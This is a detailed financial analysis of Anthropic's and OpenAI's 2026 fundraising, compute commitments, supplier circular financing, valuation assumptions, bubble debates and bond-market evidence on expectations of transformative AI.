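The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon holds notes with a principal of $6.2 billion that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, so every rise in its share price increases the debt and counts as a loss.

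No cash leaves Anthropic. The other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once Amazon converts its notes, and the fully diluted share count already allows for that. Anyone who values Anthropic on that count and then subtracts the notes as debt counts them twice.

The effect will continue after the listing, because notes covering about 1.55 billion shares remain unconverted. The rise from $83 to the December 3 closing price of $121.04 added roughly $59 billion to their value. If an excellent quarter raised the share price, Anthropic could report a very large net loss because the notes would be worth more.

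Anthropic's operating cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from negative $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI loses far more from its operations than Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $5.7 billion and its operating margin about −122%, according to a report by The Information cited in augment.market's *Anthropic's S-1*. That implies a loss of about $7 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That would make the loss about $13.6 billion. If both reports are right, OpenAI's loss grew slightly faster than its sales. The factor of 24 is a rough guide because the two labs' accounts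 differ.

In September the *Financial Times* described a private OpenAI presentation that projected a free-cash-flow deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, as Peterson notes. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and working-capital needs. OpenAI buys more of its chips and servers outright than Anthropic, which mostly rents. Buying hardware reduces free cash flow immediately, but its cost is added to the operating loss over several years.

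The projected deficit averages $56 billion a year. OpenAI's $122 billion round would cover a little over two years of deficits. Without the $35 billion that Amazon promised only on certain conditions, it would cover about a year and a half.

### Computing commitments

Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash by mid-2026, but it went on to raise more than $100 billion to cover future bills rather than past losses. In September its reported computing commitments were $518 billion over about a decade, and it had to pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. By November 10 its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

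Anthropic may never have to pay some of its commitments. When these stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay for computing, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

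When Anthropic's commitments fall due matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. At that average, existing commitments would take about 60% of 2028 revenue if the forecast holds, and more than 170% if revenue stays at its third-quarter level.

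In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If the lab arranges too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it arranges too much, its revenue can't cover the bills. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Selling shares gives the company further protection because it doesn't have to repay shareholders if demand is lower than expected.

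### Round sizes and AI's share of venture funding

OpenAI's fundraising grew from $1 billion in 2019 to $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic's rounds grew from $120 million in 2021 to $65 billion in May 2026.

Anthropic's listing was larger still. EconoTimes puts the final sale at 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders and $91.6 billion to Anthropic. The press figure of $81 billion evidently left out the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Including the $26 billion private sale to suppliers, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion in November, almost as much as OpenAI raised in March.

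AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026). OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's rounds of $3.5 billion and $13 billion total $56.5 billion, or at most 28% of the AI funding. Without those three rounds, AI's share of technology funding would have been about 42%.

Funding became much more concentrated in 2026. OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's February and May rounds totalled $217 billion, more than S&P Global's rounded figure for funding to all AI companies worldwide in 2025. Few venture funds can invest on that scale, which helps explain why the labs sought money from their suppliers.

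### The suppliers that became shareholders

A strategic investor also does business with the lab it invests in. Amazon, which promised $50 billion in OpenAI's March round, sells cloud computing, and Nvidia, which promised $30 billion, sells AI chips. SoftBank, which also promised $30 billion, is mainly an investment group, but it controls the chip designer Arm and is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

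Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested undisclosed amounts.

Seven suppliers then bought $26 billion of stock alongside the November listing. The figures for the purchases below, and most of the contract figures, come from Cape Fear Advisors.

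| Supplier | Stock bought | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud computing, about $121 billion committed |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to 2 gigawatts of AI chip capacity |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leased equipment, about $125 billion of rent over five years |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing, at least $47 billion to June 2033 |
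| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Its parent, TSMC, manufactures AI chips |

The suppliers paid the same $83 as the public, but most of them had agreed to invest before anyone knew that price. AMD was fulfilling part of a promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock, which it made in July as part of its chip sales agreement. Google was using rights from an earlier financing agreement. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that this purchase fulfilled that agreement. The $26 billion is therefore weak evidence of what the suppliers thought Anthropic was worth in November.

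They also received non-voting shares, so their purchases gave them a claim on Anthropic's profits without a say in how it is run.

Some of the largest promises, including Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI, depend on the lab's success. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends partly on computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These conditions protect the suppliers, but a lab that missed its revenue targets could lose funding when it most needed the money.

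### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a lab that spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab at a post-money valuation of $200 billion and receives 5% of the company. The lab spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports an extra $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit. It has $4 billion less cash and a stake worth $10 billion.

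The lab uses the chips to train and run a better model, and its sales rise. A year later another investor pays 50% more per share. The chipmaker now values its stake at $15 billion and reports a $5 billion gain, though it has sold none of its shares.

Whether the chipmaker got its stake cheaply depends on whether another customer would have bought the chips. If they would have gone unsold, the stake cost the chipmaker only $4 billion, as though it had valued the lab at $80 billion, and it could afford to accept a headline price that no ordinary investor would pay. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, the chipmaker gave up that sale and paid full price for its stake. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing in the third quarter suggests that capacity was scarce in 2026, which makes it more likely that the chipmaker paid full price.

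Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is an unusually direct form of circular financing. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for equipment rent, and Anthropic can use the notes only for that purpose. If they apply to the lease in the table, they could cover a third of the rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $100 of postponed rent grows to about $156 after five years.

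### The gains that investors booked

The suppliers' paper gains are already large enough to distort their profits. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports from Amazon's quarterly filing that the company marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by a further $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after Anthropic's May round.

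Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained $99.03 billion that quarter on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SpaceX listed in June, so Anthropic accounts for only part of the gain. The next quarter, Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its total operating income that quarter was $40.58 billion.

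Amazon records changes in the value of its Anthropic convertible notes separately from its profit, so its largest gain doesn't appear there. Shortly before the listing, it valued its $6.2 billion of notes at $146.2 billion. The rise in Anthropic's share price therefore produces a huge loss for Anthropic but no matching profit for Amazon.

### Do suppliers inflate the price?

S&P Global argues that circular deals inflate big technology companies' earnings and concentrate risk among a few firms. It also says that the labs' complex financing obscures true demand. If suppliers pay for the growth that justifies a lab's next valuation, and then report profits from that valuation, the price may reflect little outside judgement.

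The usual reply is that Anthropic also gets money from customers and financial investors. More than 11,900 customers each accounted for at least $100,000 of its revenue over a year, and its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 44% of revenue came through cloud providers' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The cloud companies that run those marketplaces are also investors, but the money spent there comes from businesses that use Claude. Financial investors such as Sequoia and Fidelity also bought shares in the May round.

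The share of each round that suppliers provided gives a rough test of the two positions.

| Round | Total | From suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $80 billion | 66% |
| The same, without Amazon's conditional money | $87 billion | $45 billion | 52% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | At least $15 billion | At least 23% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | $26 billion | 22% |

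The charge is much stronger against OpenAI's March valuation than against Anthropic's listing. Counting SoftBank as a supplier would raise the suppliers' share of OpenAI's round to 90% and leave $12 billion from everyone else. At Anthropic's listing, public investors provided more than three-quarters of the money, and the suppliers accepted whatever price the sale produced. The suppliers may still have supported that price a little, since without them Anthropic would have had to raise less or find $26 billion elsewhere.

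Outside investors led OpenAI's autumn round at a valuation 47% above March's, so supplier money can't be the only thing supporting OpenAI's price. But the round had raised at most $15 billion by early December, less than a fifth of what suppliers promised in March. That suggests suppliers have mattered more to how much OpenAI can raise than to its price per share, although a lab that could raise much less would also grow more slowly and be worth less.

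The suppliers' finances are also under strain. Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from +$14.8 billion the year before. AMD raised $4.75 billion in its largest ever bond sale weeks after promising Anthropic up to $5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). If suppliers cut their funding, OpenAI would have more money to replace than Anthropic, and less time to do so because its losses are larger.

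## What the prices assume, and whether they are a bubble

A lab's price is justified only if the lab eventually earns enough cash, whoever supplies the money. A reverse cash-flow valuation starts from the price and calculates the revenue the lab would need to justify it. Peterson did this in October 2026 for OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

### Working back from the price

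The calculation adds up a lab's free cash flow over ten years, then adds a terminal value for all the years after that. It discounts every amount, because investors value a dollar in 2036 less than a dollar today:

λP = Σ Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)^t + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

The sum covers years one to ten.

| Term | Meaning | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Announced valuation | $852 billion or $965 billion |
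| λ | Part of that price that the operations must justify | All of it (1) |
| Rₜ | Revenue in year t, starting from the run rate | $24 billion or $47 billion at the start |
| mₜ | Cash margin, or free cash flow as a share of revenue | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% |
| g | Growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Part of the terminal value that counts | All of it (1) |

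If revenue grows by the same percentage every year, the only unknown is R₁₀, revenue in year ten. In the reference case, R₁₀ is $1.32 trillion for OpenAI and $1.47 trillion for Anthropic. To reach those figures, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year and Anthropic's by 41%. For comparison, Nvidia had revenue of $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August, an annual rate of $384 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

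Most of the value comes from the terminal term, which covers all cash generated after year ten. At a 25% margin, OpenAI's year-ten revenue yields $330 billion of cash, which grows 2% to $337 billion the year after. Dividing that by 13%, the 15% discount rate minus the 2% growth rate, gives a year-ten value of $2.59 trillion. Discounting this over ten years means dividing it by 4.05, which leaves $640 billion, or 75% of the $852 billion price. The first five years contribute about $6 billion in total.

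The required revenue depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Final margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Half the terminal value | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |
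| Operations worth 75% of the price | $982 billion | $1,090 billion |

A 10% discount rate is closer to what investors expect from a large listed company, and 15% leaves more room for the risk that a lab fails. The 40% margin is harder to defend. Peterson compares the labs with the software company ServiceNow, which turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying equipment, and the consultancy Accenture, which turned 15.6% into cash. To reach 40%, a lab would have to exceed ServiceNow's margin while still paying to train new models. OpenAI also projects a worse start than the reference case assumes, and including its projected deficit in the first five years raises its requirement to $1.63 trillion.

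Prices have risen since these rounds. Starting from current revenue, the reference assumptions require about $1.9 trillion from OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and about $3.4 trillion from Anthropic at its early-December valuation of $2.2 trillion.

### The case that growth justifies the prices

Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia invested on this view when they led Anthropic's May round, and revenue has since grown much faster than the reference case assumes. That case assumes OpenAI's revenue will grow from $24 billion to $54 billion in two years, but by autumn the company was already telling investors to expect $50 billion. It assumes Anthropic will reach $66 billion after one year, but the company's third-quarter revenue was already $68 billion annualized. This rapid growth is also why the labs' revenue multiples fell while their prices rose.

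Peterson estimates that OpenAI could reach about $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2028 if its planned data centres open on time and earn as much per unit of computing power as its capacity did in 2025. The reference case requires only about $72 billion by then.

Doubling a lab's starting revenue lowers the revenue it must earn in year ten by only 2% to 3%, because so much of the value comes later. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, more than the 41% that the reference case requires in a year. Sustaining 41% annual growth will be harder once revenue is in the hundreds of billions.

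At that size, total customer spending on AI may be the limit. The research firm Gartner forecast about $1 trillion of spending on AI software and services in 2026. If that reached $5 trillion in 2036, the two labs would need 56% of it in the reference case, or 15% with the lower discount rate and higher margin. Subscriptions alone would not bring in that much. By Peterson's estimate, 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year. In February, OpenAI had a little over 50 million and 9 million, respectively. Nearly all the remaining revenue would have to come from businesses that pay by use.

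### The case that the prices are a bubble

An asset is in a bubble when its price exceeds any plausible value of its future cash flows and buyers pay the excess because they expect to resell the asset for more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) expresses this as price = fundamental value + bubble. The bubble part pays no cash, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow as fast as the return they require. If that return is 15%, they must expect a $300 billion excess today to grow to $345 billion next year.

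A February 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that AI valuations were following the dot-com pattern, in which investors valued a useful technology at more than its profits could support. It put the true gross margins of many AI companies between the low teens and the twenties, compared with 70% to 80% for traditional software. It also argued that companies were counting one-off and usage-based contracts as recurring revenue, that customers won quickly might not renew, and that circular investing was widespread.

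For the frontier labs, the best version of this argument is that a price above $1 trillion needs high margins, loyal customers and a large market share all at once. If rival models are nearly as good and customers can switch easily, a lab must either cut its prices, which lowers its margin, or lose market share.

Some evidence suggests that customers can switch easily. Many of Anthropic's large customers had no long-term contract, and researchers have found that some customers move between providers of the same open model when prices change. Efficiency gains can also reduce what customers pay. On the cloud platform Vercel, OpenAI's models processed nearly twice as much text in July 2026 as in June, but the list-price value of that usage rose by only about 15%.

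A 15% rise in one month is still fast growth, and the gross-margin complaint doesn't fit Anthropic well. Its gross margin was reportedly above 80% in September, before deducting training costs and payments to distributors. Its customer base has also broadened. Two customers provided 24% of its revenue in 2025, and the five largest provided about the same share in the first nine months of 2026. Training costs are the remaining doubt, because if a lab must keep spending heavily on new models just to hold its customers, a high gross margin won't turn into a high cash margin.

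Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think the prices of highly profitable chip companies are better supported than those of privately held model developers, whose accounts and share terms are hard to see. They propose combining cash-flow valuation with statistical tests for explosive price growth, measures of hype, and checks on whether data-centre spending pays for itself. But they don't run these tests, so their conclusion is a judgement from existing evidence, made before Anthropic had published its accounts. The price-growth tests would be hard to apply to OpenAI anyway, because only eight of its valuations from 2021 to 2026 are known.

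The International Monetary Fund's 2026 scenario note, as Wang and Chen summarize it, treats AI as a transition whose results depend on how quickly the technology spreads, how ready institutions are, and whether the financial system stays stable. This gives regulators a reason to prepare for several outcomes, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what a lab is worth.

### The autumn slump

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 index of large American companies dropped 4.4% on November 5, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months. Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq lost 17.9% between October 6 and November 20, while Nvidia lost 47.5%, including 14% on the last day.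 Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) described falls that reached cloud companies and Caterpillar, which supplies power equipment to data centres.

In August, Nvidia had forecast record sales of $108 billion for the quarter in which the slump began, so investors were probably changing their minds about later years rather than reacting to weak current sales. Such a change can burst a bubble, but it can also cause large swings in a sensible valuation when most of the cash is expected many years from now. In Peterson's reference case for OpenAI, raising the discount rate from 15% to 16% cuts the value by 13%, slightly more than the 11% that OpenAI took off its asking price in October.

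The slump also had a plausible cause in the real economy, since limits on data centres would restrict how much computing the labs could sell. Anthropic's shares had more than recovered by early December. The fall is therefore better evidence that AI prices are fragile than that they were too high. Wang and Chen cite research on earlier booms that supports this distinction, finding that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't reliably predict low average returns.

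### The case that the prices are too low

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have talked about economic growth of 5%, 10% or more a year. If they are right and the leading labs keep even a modest part of the gains, today's prices could be far too low. AI that does AI research would strengthen the case for higher prices, because it could improve the labs' products while reducing their costs.

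Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave this view an economic basis in 2023. They argued that long-term interest rates would have been higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, so either such AI was decades away or markets were "radically underestimating" it. Anyone who accepts the second explanation has reason to think that investors undervalue the labs too.

That last step is uncertain because a technology can transform the economy without making its inventors rich. Competition may pass most of the benefit to customers, and companies that own factories, laboratories or distribution networks may keep much of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI and built its own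 models because it needed AI designed for its machines. The labs are trying to capture more of these gains by investing in other businesses. OpenAI has taken a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company.

Governments might also tax or take control of a company that became so important. In the worst outcome, an AI catastrophe, the shares would be worth nothing.

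### What a price implies about transformative AI

Suppose a lab's price is $1 trillion. Investors think it would be worth $0.7 trillion today if they knew the future would be ordinary, and $10 trillion if they knew it would bring transformative AI. If p is the probability of transformative AI, then:

$1 trillion = p × $10 trillion + (1 − p) × $0.7 trillion

This gives p = 0.3 / 9.3, or about 3%. If the lab would be worth only $0.3 trillion in an ordinary future, p rises to 0.7 / 9.7, or about 7%.

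The result depends just as much on the lab's value in the transformative future. If competition left the lab worth $2 trillion rather than $10 trillion, the first calculation would give 23%. Investors may also care less about money that arrives when everyone is rich. If they valued a dollar in the transformative future half as much as a dollar in the ordinary one, the $10 trillion would count as $5 trillion and the implied probability would be 7% instead of 3%.

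The price alone therefore can't establish what probability investors assigned to transformative AI, or even that it was above zero. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, OpenAI's March valuation required $347 billion of revenue in year ten, less than Nvidia's annualized revenue in August. An investor who expected OpenAI to become another very large technology company could have paid that price without believing in transformative AI at all.

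### Why economists look at interest rates

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg in September 2026 that share prices are a poor signal because they "reflect many different things". Competition might leave the labs like the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, which make money but are far less profitable than Google or Apple. Faster growth could also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. At a 25% margin, raising the discount rate from 10% to 15% increases OpenAI's required revenue from $571 billion to $1.32 trillion.

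The argument of Chow and colleagues avoids the question of which company wins. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. Good and bad versions of transformative AI should both raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a simple model:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + γ × expected growth

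Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

Halperin's rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would mean rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to data-centre spending, though there may be other causes. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, reports that many estimates of the long-run real rate have risen by only about one point since 2020, and that the most prominent explanations involve government policy.

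### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is a more direct test. It measures how yields on US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, change around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from November 2022 to December 2025. It tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and uses a regression to separate releases whose windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see whether chance could explain the changes.

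Yields fell around the releases, although the simple theory predicts that good AI news will raise them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a change as extreme about 4% of the time within 15 days either side, but 13% of the time within 30 days either side, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

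The paper then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only for the 17. In the simple model, with γ set to 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

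Halperin told Roytburg that the fall in yields "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". That reading was easier to defend in the earlier version of the paper, where Andrews and Farboodi reported lower yields around releases in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't fit the newer result well, because yields fell most when forecasters thought progress had sped up. Share prices don't suggest disappointment either. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1% over the three days around 29 frontier releases.

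Yields could also have fallen because investors expected government debt to become safer, rather than because they were disappointed. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes this debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. Any explanation must also account for the finding in Björkegren (2025), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose files anyone can download.

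AI's effect on interest rates may depend most on who owns the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen when AI gains go to households that own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less. If the gains were shared this way, low interest rates could coexist with an AI boom and would no longer show that investors think transformative AI is far away.
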